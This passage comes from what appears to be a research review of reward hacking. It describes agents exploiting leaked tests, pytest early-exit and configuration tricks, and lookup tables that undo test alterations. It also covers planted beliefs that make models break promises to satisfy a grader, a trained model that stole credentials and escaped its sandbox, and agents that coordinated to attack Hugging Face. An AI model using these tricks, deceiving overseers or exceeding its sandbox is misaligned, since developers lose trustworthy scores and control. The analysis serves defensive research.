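These checks are best suited to flaws that can be detected in a single session. A policy that slowly learned a judge's preferences, like the ones in CHERRL, would run no suspicious commands, and its scores probably wouldn't cluster at one value. In this run, a language model graded the tasks with rubrics, and the team's tally of judge failures includes only practical ones, such as missing verdicts and timeouts. That is only weak evidence that the judge had no preferences the policy could exploit.

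General Reasoning, which produced this record, also built most of the environments, trained the policy and decided what counted as a hack. For each kind of fix, it counted the environments that needed at least one, not the sessions in which the policy exploited the flaw.

The record also doesn't show which behaviors the policy learned from reward. The policy started from 38,374 examples produced by another model, GLM-5.2, which may have passed on its own habits, and an agent can copy a leaked answer the first time it sees one. To measure the effect of reward, the team would have had to track one hack across training steps and compare the policy with one that got no reward for that hack.

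### What the team trusted

Agents in this run have administrator rights in their sandbox, so they can rewrite almost any file there, including the compiler, the graded inputs and the program that runs their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore assume that an agent will use every ability it has, and they trust nothing inside the sandbox. They do trust gVisor (the software that separates the sandbox from the host machine), the server that runs the environment, and outside services such as the proxy that controls network traffic.

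Under the threat model, the reference answers and hidden tests are secret. The answers stay on the server, and the tests enter the sandbox only when the agent submits its work. Several environments had left the tests where agents could find them. Those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory at submission and delete them afterwards.

The other defences should also work against an agent that knows about them. One guards against an agent replacing the compiler with a doctored copy. Linux records a modification time for each file's contents, which an agent can reset, and a change time, which the system updates whenever the file's contents or attributes change. To falsify the change time, an agent would need to set the system clock, which the sandbox forbids. The server lists the important files and their change times at the start, and checks them against that list after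 grading, before it gives any credit.

Zarov and colleagues note that the tools that produce the listing run inside the sandbox, so an agent could replace several of them at once with versions that hide its changes. The team had not seen an agent do this, and a log outside the sandbox records every tool call.

The team also rejected some stricter designs. One would have run every submission in a jail, a more tightly restricted part of the sandbox, and refused to grade if the jail failed, but an agent could then have turned every grade into an error by disabling the jail. Another would have built and graded submissions on the server. This would have made tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but it would also have run the agent's code next to the reference answers.

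### Answers handed to the agent

In 60 environments, the policy received an answer, a rubric or the names of hidden tests, most often through feedback text. Sometimes the software running the agent revealed the answer by copying a whole tool result, including metadata, into the agent's context, or by showing the agent an error message so that it could try again. The agent didn't have to search for anything in these cases, so a monitor for suspicious commands would have found none. The repaired environments report only correctness, scores and counts. Scores and counts still reveal a little with each submission, as the leaderboard attacks showed.

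Fourteen environments, some of which may also be among the 60, let agents recover a solution from elsewhere or tamper with something the grader relied on. SWE-smith, a set of tasks with bugs planted in working code, stored each bug as an uncommitted change, so one standard command displayed the bug and another undid it. SWE-Gym, which uses real GitHub projects, kept each project's full history, including the official fix. In a set of coding tasks from the MiMo developers, the finished implementation was still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks, or 19 percent.

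That last case is surprising, because *MiMo-V2.6* describes a thorough search for such leaks. Its developers removed later commits from every task, then used a "hack agent" to look for exploits. They fixed what it found and reran it until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment. Either the tasks that General Reasoning used had not been through the same process, or the hack agent missed the branch. The search still uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen in training. Confirmed hacks then stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout the final training run, though this figure excludes any hacks the grader could not confirm.

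Other developers describe similar precautions without giving counts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) report cleaning version histories and using language models to look for hacks. The Beam developers give a confirmed hack a reward of zero, as the MiMo developers do, while the IQuest-Q1 developers exclude it from training. If another attempt in the group succeeded without hacking, a reward of zero gives the hack a negative advantage, so training makes the hack less likely. Excluding the hack only prevents training from reinforcing it.

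### One route closed, another opened

OpenSWE, another set of tasks built from real projects, also exposed the official fixes through version history. The team rebuilt the histories so that agents could not reach anything after the starting commit. In a later audit, agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the project or the proposed change from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58 and the rest averaged 0.05, so the 24 earned about 87 percent of all the reward. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from sessions with such downloads.

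The sessions with downloads may have involved different tasks from the rest, a problem that also made the Qwen Team's smaller gap hard to interpret. But agents tend to search for answers on hard tasks, where honest attempts would score lower. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave several coding models 20 difficult tasks in a sandbox with no network and no leaked history. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems, and some went through the version history and then the rest of the disk. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, but tested only finished models.

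In training, the new route would start to spread immediately. If six attempts in a group of 16 downloaded the fix and scored 0.58 each, while the other ten scored 0.05 each, the six would each get an advantage of 1.29 and the ten would each get −0.77.

The run's sampling schedule could add to the effect. It sampled an environment more often when the average reward there had been moving in one direction, which usually means the policy is learning. A newly discovered exploit also raises the average reward, so the schedule should send more rollouts to the flawed environment. This follows from the sampling formula, but Zarov and colleagues did not measure it.

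The number of cheating attempts an audit finds also depends on how it defines an attempt. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Qwen3-32B looking up future commits during reinforcement learning on uncleaned tasks, and measures this by counting commands such as `git log --all`, which lists the history of every branch. Gui considers the same command ordinary engineering practice and does not count it as cheating. The figure of 24 sessions is more reliable because it counts actual downloads.

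General Reasoning couldn't disconnect the OpenSWE sandboxes because setting up a task requires downloads, so the proxy outside the sandbox now allows or refuses each request according to its host, path and method. The rules become stricter before the agent's first command.

Even these rules have to cover indirect routes. In tasks written in the Go programming language, the public package server would supply any later version of the project, and copies of the project under other owners' names carried the same releases. The team had to block all of these by name before allowing access to the server. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar case in Python, in which a model assigned to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read its source code.

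### A table that matched 518 altered programs

In one group of environments, agents had to build complex software from scratch. In the C compiler environment, agents could read the test programs, but the environment renamed the programs' variables and changed their spacing before grading. This was supposed to catch compilers that merely looked up stored outputs. The sandbox contained gcc, a standard C compiler, because the agent's compiler needed it for the last steps of producing a runnable program.

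One agent ran gcc on all the programs and stored the outputs in a table. It replaced every name in each program with a placeholder and removed comments and spacing, so that `total = total + 5;` and `x = x + 5;` both became `_=_+5;`. It then computed a hash, a short code, from the result and used it to look up the output. The renamed programs had the same hashes as the originals, so the table matched all 518. The agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

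Codex had built a similar table in the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, where the held-out tests exposed it. The altered programs should have exposed the table here, but the agent could undo the alterations.

The team then tried rewrites that change more than names and spacing, such as writing constants in another form, adding redundant parentheses and inserting statements that do nothing. For example, `x = x + 5;` might become `x = (x + 0x5);;`. These rewrites raised the table's miss rate from 0 to 98.6 percent. But the list of rewrites is part of the grader's design, and an agent that learns it can remove the parentheses and empty statements and convert the constants before looking up the program.

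Zarov and colleagues call generating new test programs for each build the complete fix, since no table can hold the output of a program that did not exist when the agent wrote the table. But this works only against tables. Another agent's compiler produced code that called gcc, which would have worked on new programs too. To prevent this, the team now checks how agents build their software. In the Rust environments, for example, neither the finished program nor any program it produces may contain a function that starts another program.

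Randomised tests can also fail when their seeds are fixed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined rollouts that had passed their tasks' tests and that other researchers had used to train an open coding agent. In one rollout, the tests drew random values from fixed seeds. The agent's code recognised those seeds from the behaviour of the random generator, then returned answers from a table. Rajan ran 873 patches beside the correct fix, and a reviewing model judged 60 of them (6.9 percent) to be wrong fixes. No person checked these judgments.

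### Scores for a constant answer

In 16 environments the team had to repair what it calls a constant-answer floor, a high score that the policy can earn without doing the task. One environment asked for a graphics driver, and 93 percent of the visible cases that tested compiling were supposed to fail to compile. A driver that compiled nothing earned about 80 percent of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

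In another environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers and elsewhere. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, 75 percent of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. Some of these agents may have submitted unfinished interpreters that failed on everything rather than taking a shortcut, but the reward was the same, so training would reinforce that output either way.

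Hiding the tests does little to prevent this, because the policy can learn the most common answer from its rewards.

Chance-corrected scoring is the team's main repair. Suppose the task is to write a program that decides whether a date exists, and the grader has 100 hidden dates. Ten are valid and 90 are invalid, such as 30 February. A program that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time. One way to correct for this is Youden's J, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also uses to describe how well a noisy reward separates good answers from bad ones:

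J = (share of valid dates accepted) − (share of invalid dates accepted).

| Program | Valid dates accepted (of 10) | Invalid dates rejected (of 90) | Share correct | Product of the two rates | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin (average) | 5 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest but incomplete | 8 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
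| Full calendar rule | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program that rejects everything has a higher share correct than the honest but incomplete one, but its J is zero. Any program that ignores its input accepts valid and invalid dates equally often, so its J averages zero regardless of its acceptance rate.

One environment, which tested cryptographic software, used the product of the two rates instead. Under this rule, a constant answer scores zero, but guessing by coin toss earns a quarter of the marks. Zarov and colleagues simulated a program that guessed this way and estimated its score at about 12,200, eight times the score of a partial reference implementation.

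A program can still get a positive J by luck. With only ten valid dates, the J of a program that guesses by coin toss has a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the designer replaced negative scores with zero, guessing would score about 0.07 on average. Adding valid dates or keeping negative scores would reduce this average.

Some floors occur in tasks without yes-or-no answers. In a chemistry task, agents had to propose the ingredients for making a given molecule, and the grader measured how closely the proposal resembled the true ingredients. A molecule resembles its own ingredients, so an agent could submit the molecule itself and score 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. The team's repairs for floors include setting the zero point of the score at what a trivial answer earns and adding automatic tests to check that an empty submission, or one that always passes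 or always fails, scores about zero.

### Which repairs depended on a secret

Some fixes for the reward hacks still depend more than others on keeping the grader hidden from the policy. The counts for each kind of fix overlap because one environment could need several.

| Flaw | Environments repaired | Main repair | Does the repair rely on a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference in the agent's context | 60 | Report only correctness, scores and counts | Yes, the same answer as before |
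| Solutions recoverable elsewhere | 14 | Add tests at submission, clean histories, restrict the network | Yes, and the solution is often public |
| Existing tools used in a from-scratch build | 15 | Check the source code and the build | No |
| Lookup tables | 2 | Alter the test programs or generate new ones | Yes, but fresh programs renew it for each build |
| Constant-answer floors | 16 | Chance-corrected scores | No |

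Correcting the most common flaw meant making the reference answer secret again. The answer is fairly easy to keep secret once it stays on the server, but a fix on GitHub is much harder to protect because the team has to find and block every route to it.

Fresh test programs meet the criterion described earlier for a key. Chance-corrected scoring and build checks are parts of the design that can be fully disclosed to the policy. A policy that has learned the formula for J still can't raise its average score by guessing, and a policy told that its program may not start other programs still has to write the compiler.

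Removing the need for a secret can introduce other errors. In 23 environments, the team had to fix checks that blocked honest builds, or results that the grader or an output limit had hidden. If a strict check gives honest work a zero, training pushes the policy away from that work. Zarov and colleagues therefore treat runtime warnings as information rather than grounds for a zero, and design blocks so that the environment can re-evaluate them.

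Changes to the sandbox cannot stop a model from using what it remembers from pretraining. In an environment about betting on cricket, agents won 61.8 percent of their bets, compared with the 57.5 percent expected in a well-calibrated market. The gap could mean that the model remembered some results, but skilful betting could also produce it. In a simulator of catastrophe insurance, the team altered the historical storms so that agents could not identify the season. As with the altered C programs, this protects the reward only if the policy cannot work out the originals.

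## What models do with written information about their graders

Pretraining data includes manuals for testing tools, articles about benchmarks and papers on reward hacking, all of which explain how graders tend to work. A policy may act on this information without ever inspecting its own grader. This is different from learning a bias through reward alone, as in the CHERRL runs, and from looking up the answers to a particular benchmark. It is also harder to study, because nobody knows exactly what a model learned from trillions of words of web text. Researchers therefore write text about graders themselves and compare models trained on different versions of it.

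### Planting a belief with invented documents

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to measure reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards rather than on what developers or users want. When the grader rewards what users want, a policy that serves the grader behaves identically to one that serves users. The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour followed.

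They did this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe the claims in them. The researchers write a few paragraphs describing a world in which some claim is true. A language model splits the description into facts and expands them into thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study then trains on these as it did in pretraining, by predicting the next word.

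One claim was that OpenAI's grader favors Python code with list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, over code with explicit loops. In one fictional screencast script, solutions using comprehensions passed 96 percent of code quality checks. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (word fragments). The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, because a model could have copied such an example.

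Stating the claim in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may not believe an odd claim it reads there, and a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader and the users was a test and submitted code in the users' preferred style.

Planting a single claim also failed. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a helpful model that learns of the grader's taste might assume that users share it. Højmark and colleagues therefore planted two opposing claims in each copy of a model. One copy read that the grader wants a feature *f* and the users want its opposite, and the other copy read the reverse. If R is the share of answers with the feature, the gap is

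R(grader wants *f*, users don't) − R(users want *f*, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap showed each version siding with the party it was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which the team attributes to that version's weak training and to the original model's leanings.

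### Honesty that depends on the grader

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at successive stages of the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader's preferred style grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and EU law, changed little.

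Two of these checkpoints also read documents about honesty. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. In the test, the model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
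|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Reading that the grader rewards honesty caused the change. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they all discuss honesty and so brought it to mind. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

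In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, although the invented documents never appeared in its prompt. It then reasoned that giving up would fail the grader's unit tests, so it made the promise and broke it.

The team found that the growing gap was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so recalling more of the documents. However, the evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks.

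A further experiment tested whether learning to cheat makes a model more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, with comprehensions as the feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS 120B and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents discussed OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Neither set of documents mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat in one specific way had made both models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

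### Flaws that training never rewarded

Højmark and colleagues measured how models behaved after reading the documents, without attaching rewards to the planted claims. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues combined documents with rewards. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, which are judges trained to imitate human ratings. The invented flaws included preferring recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, read documents describing a fictional Oxford study that had discovered all 52.

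The team then trained the model on examples of answers that exploited 47 of the flaws, followed by reinforcement learning with a simulated judge that really had those 47. They removed every example in which one of the other five flaws could have applied, and exploiting those five did not affect the simulated judge's scores. The model nevertheless began to exploit them too. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Two other ways of choosing the five gave similar results.

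After only reading the documents, the model exploited the flaws about as often as before. Models that went through the later training without the documents showed these behaviours much less than models that had both. The model needed both the text, which listed the flaws, and the rewards, which taught it that exploiting such flaws is rewarded.

The trained model also used reward model flaws that it first read about in the prompt. The team gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and asked about a different article on solar panels. The model put its answer in a pointless code block more often than when the article attributed this preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the training on flaws, the rates were nearly the same.

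This weakens the argument that a scoring quirk is safe if the policy never samples the behaviour it rewards. A policy that has learned to do whatever graders reward can produce a behaviour it has read about, even if it was never rewarded for that behaviour before. But Marks and colleagues made this easier than it would be in practice. Their documents spelled out each flaw, and the training examples demonstrated most of them. In a version without those examples, the model still learned the general habit from reinforcement learning, but the examples helped ensure that it tried the behaviours.

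### Documents about the test set-up

Documents can also describe a grader that the policy will actually face. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. The grader used pytest, which runs the submitted code and loads some of the files that come with it. A submission could therefore pass dishonestly by ending the program early with a code that signals success, returning an object that compares equal to anything, or adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

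Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on invented documents about the execution and testing environment, then went through ordinary instruction training. The prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention reward hacking. All four models developed hacks over 500 steps of GRPO. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began using the early exit later than the other models and used it less.

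Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one. The stricter grader loaded the program without pytest and compared its output as text, which defeats all three tricks. But it ran the same test inputs as the flawed grader, so it still passed some programs in which the Qwen models had hard-coded the answers.

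The hacks were often hard to see in the models' reasoning. In nearly all their hacked submissions, Gemma and Llama either left the trick out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. The two Qwen models did so in about 30 percent of theirs.

In a separate set of runs, the prompt described the three tricks, and its instructions ranged from asking for them to forbidding them. All four models hacked, and forbidding the tricks only delayed and reduced the hacking. This matches the weakness of prompts noted earlier.

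The evidence that the documents caused the hacking is less direct. Hu and colleagues also tested whether other models would copy hacks from the work of agents that had only read the documents or only gone through reinforcement learning. Copying was close to zero in both cases, but not for agents that had gone through both stages. This suggests that the hacking needed both, although an agent can hack without other models copying it.

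If the documents did matter, hiding the grading script would have offered little protection. Anyone who grades Python code is likely to use pytest, and its manual explains how it loads configuration files.

### Code written by other agents

Agents can also pick up information about a grader from each other's work. Hu and colleagues took two models that had learned to hack and showed samples of their passing code to 14 clean models. The samples came from other tasks, and the clean models' weights stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5 percent of its submissions when shown three samples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and in 84.9 percent when shown ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent, but when its first attempt failed and it saw the error messages, it hacked in 14.5 percent of cases with three samples and 24.9 percent with ten.

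Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack spreads through a chain of agents, each learning from the passing code of the one before. Suppose hacks make up a small share x of the passing code, and each agent sees k samples. About kx of the agents then see one hack. Let θ be the chance that such an agent hacks successfully, and u the chance that an agent with clean samples passes honestly. In the next generation the share of hacks is roughly

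x′ = (kθ/u) x.

The hack spreads if kθ exceeds u. With five samples and θ = 0.1, its share shrinks by more than a third at each step if agents solve 80 percent of the tasks honestly, but doubles if they solve 25 percent. Hacks therefore spread more easily on hard tasks, where there is little honest code to dilute them.

On hard tasks, the early-exit trick became more common along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even though only the first agent had seen the original hacker's code. Comments justifying the trick also became more frequent and more persuasive. When a lab's agents read each other's code, a way to exploit a grader can spread among them even if none of them has seen the grader.

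### Signs of a grader in the prompt

A single sentence in a prompt can also give a model information about its grader. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The model, which they named Hacker-Opus, learned about graders by being graded rather than by reading planted documents.

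After this training, Hacker-Opus's behaviour depended on whether it could see a grader. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. In evaluations without a clear grader, or without a harmful option that would score well, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned.

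According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed the study, the model refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet, but it agreed when the prompt included a notice that it would be graded and the environment contained a clearly visible grader.

Hiding every sign of a grader can therefore make a safety test less informative. If the model behaves badly only when it expects a score, a test that looks ungraded will miss the behaviour that appears in training. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. They trained it only on flawed environments, so a normal training run, which also includes many sound ones, might produce a weaker version of the same habit.

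John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has offered one explanation for this split. As Astral Codex Ten understands his view, models learn that they can hack programs but can only flatter judges that use rubrics, and they correctly treat people as more like the judges. If so, hidden test scripts and hidden judges would lead to different kinds of misconduct, and a search for hacking would miss the flattery.

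### From planted documents to public text

Ordinary web text would not give a model 4,600 consecutive documents about a grader's preference in quotation marks. In a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the 10 million tokens that Højmark and colleagues used for one claim would be one part in a million. They also left out the ordinary text that the usual recipe mixes in. In their early experiments, models could state a planted belief when asked but often failed to use it on a task, and even the stronger recipe left recall low in some settings. The large gap at o3's late checkpoint therefore shows what a belief can do when a model has trained on little else, not how often ordinary training text would have this effect. Marks and colleagues also trained on their documents in a separate phase after the model's normal training, rather than scattering them through pretraining.

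But public text has advantages over invented documents. Text about pytest is mostly accurate, comes from many independent writers and agrees with what a policy sees when it runs tests. A policy also doesn't need to recall a trick often during training. If reading about it raises the chance of trying it from one in a million to one in a thousand, even a small run will almost certainly include an attempt, and the rewards can then make the trick common.

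Models also think about graders when no documents have been planted. In tests designed to bring this out, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These results don't distinguish the effect of what the models had read from the effect of earlier rewards.

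Public text is most useful to a policy when the grader follows a common design. A policy can learn from it how pytest loads files or what judges tend to like, but not which ten months a calendar grader will draw.

### Mistaken beliefs about a grader

A policy may also act on text that is wrong or out of date. If the real grader neither rewards nor penalizes the resulting behavior, training won't discourage it. The five untrained flaws in the study by Marks and colleagues were an example, and a user who asked for a soup recipe could get one that included chocolate.

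Training tends to correct a mistake about the grader that lowers reward, but only when attempts in the same group differ. Suppose a policy uses a naming style on the wrong assumption that the grader rewards it, when the style loses marks. If 90 percent of attempts use the style, about 81 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one attempt without it, and that attempt gains an advantage. If 99.9 percent use it, only 1.6 percent of groups contain such an attempt, so a mistake made in nearly every attempt can persist for a long time.

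A policy can also be wrong about whether it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues note that current models make such mistakes in their reasoning, and they expect further training to reduce them. The mistake could be dangerous if a model like Hacker-Opus took a real task for a graded one, since it might attack a real system to raise its score when there is no grader.

A lab could try to make a model more honest by falsely telling it that its grader rewards honesty. The late o3 checkpoint broke far fewer promises after reading that claim, but the experiment gave no rewards that could contradict it. Suppose the real grader rewarded only finished tasks and the policy broke its promise 9 percent of the time. About 78 percent of groups of 16 attempts would then contain at least one attempt that broke the promise, and if that attempt finished the task, it would get a higher reward than the honest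 ones. Training would soon teach the policy to ignore the claim.

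## Agents that looked for the answers or the scorer

In the previous section, models mostly acted on beliefs that researchers had planted about graders. In two incidents in 2026, agents being evaluated formed their own beliefs about graders, then searched for the hidden answers or the program that scored them.

### Answers on the open web

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers without breaking any protection if somebody has posted them online. For *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on public benchmarks and logged the pages they retrieved. One benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. For about 3.4 percent of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with the answers, from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. In one log, an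 agent compared its own result with the posted answer and submitted the posted one.

These questions might have been easier than the rest, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. NIST later described this as a fall of about 15 percent in the models' performance, which could be mistaken for a fall in the overall score. If the figure means percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is about half a point, because so few questions had leaked. That can still change the order of the leading models on a hard benchmark.

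Hugging Face lets dataset owners restrict access to approved users, but any approved user can post a copy, so Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about widely distributed secrets applies too.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used a language model to search logs of its own evaluations for cheating and had people confirm each successful cheat. One benchmark, Cybench, has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, which competitors solve by finding and submitting a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 solved challenges three times by finding published solutions online, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice fixed a bug after reading a newer version of the project.

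All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. A flag therefore resists guessing as well as a key does, but it gives no protection once a competitor publishes it.

CAISI calls this kind of cheating solution contamination and separates it from grader gaming, in which the agent submits work that the grader wrongly accepts. An agent needs to know where an answer is to take it, while fooling a grader requires knowing or guessing how the grader works.

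### An encrypted answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard questions that agents answer by searching the web, and its published answer key is encrypted. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes how Anthropic's model worked out that it was under evaluation, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers, without anyone telling it to.

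The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, but Anthropic's own documents give figures. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, which Anthropic published with the model, lists 11 problems with unintended solutions in a run where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. The 11 include every kind of unintended solution, so decryption accounts for at most 11 problems in that run, under 1 percent of the benchmark.

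Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* also lists 11 such problems for a smaller model, but that model solved only five of them on the second attempt. Its score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent. The error was small in both cases, but it was not visible in the scores. Anthropic found the cheats by examining what the agents had done, and its original detection system had missed some of them.

The encryption failed because everything needed to decrypt the answers was public. Running the benchmark requires comparing an agent's answers with the correct ones, so a benchmark that anyone can run has to let anyone decrypt its answers. Kerckhoffs could let an enemy know the cipher because the key stayed secret. When the key is published with the cipher, anyone who knows about both and makes the effort can decrypt the answers. The protection then depends on people not knowing the design, which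 is security through obscurity even if the cipher is strong.

Such encryption still keeps readable answers out of the text that developers collect for pretraining. It also stops a search engine from returning an answer to someone who types in the question, because crawlers and search engines don't try to decrypt what they collect. But it did not stop an agent that could run code and reason about why it had received such an odd question.

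A benchmark's developers could keep the key and mark submissions on their own server, much as Zarov and colleagues kept reference answers out of the sandbox. They could also give the key only to approved laboratories, but one careless user could expose all the answers. Changing the key after a leak would not help, because the leaked answers would still be correct.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

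The second incident involved far more agents and did real damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. Nearly all the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

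ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be broken through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

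METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts and messages. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's software. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

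By then, the agents could already calculate the correct flag for any task. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. The method was in a public paper, and the one value that should have been secret was still at its default. Like the default seeds discussed earlier, that value was in effect part of the design.

But the agents did not trust the calculated flags, because they had concluded from the same paper that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained without the specified flaw. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran such a check, so the calculated flags would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, trying to tamper with the programs they were attacking, the records of their own actions and the grading itself.

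Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. This is a problem for the query budgets described earlier, which limit what one agent can learn from its submissions. If 1,200 agents each make one submission, see a pass or fail and share the result, the group can collect up to 1,200 bits about their shared scorer. The agents in July got much less. METR describes one experiment that revealed a fragment of how the scorer ran, and it found no general method of passing by the time the attack ended.

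### What the agents were looking for

The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that in these evaluations the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. It had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and each agent could have more than one reason.

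| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite aim | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly looking for the scorer, and roughly 30 for solutions or records of attempts. These figures are rough because METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was also one of the two models in the attack. The categories also overlap, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt to see how the scorer had judged it.

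METR's explanation still fits better. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no intended solution, and they could calculate the flags, so a stolen answer would have helped them little. They lacked only a way to make a flag look legitimate. OpenAI's description fits the earlier stages, when agents searched for public material about their tasks.

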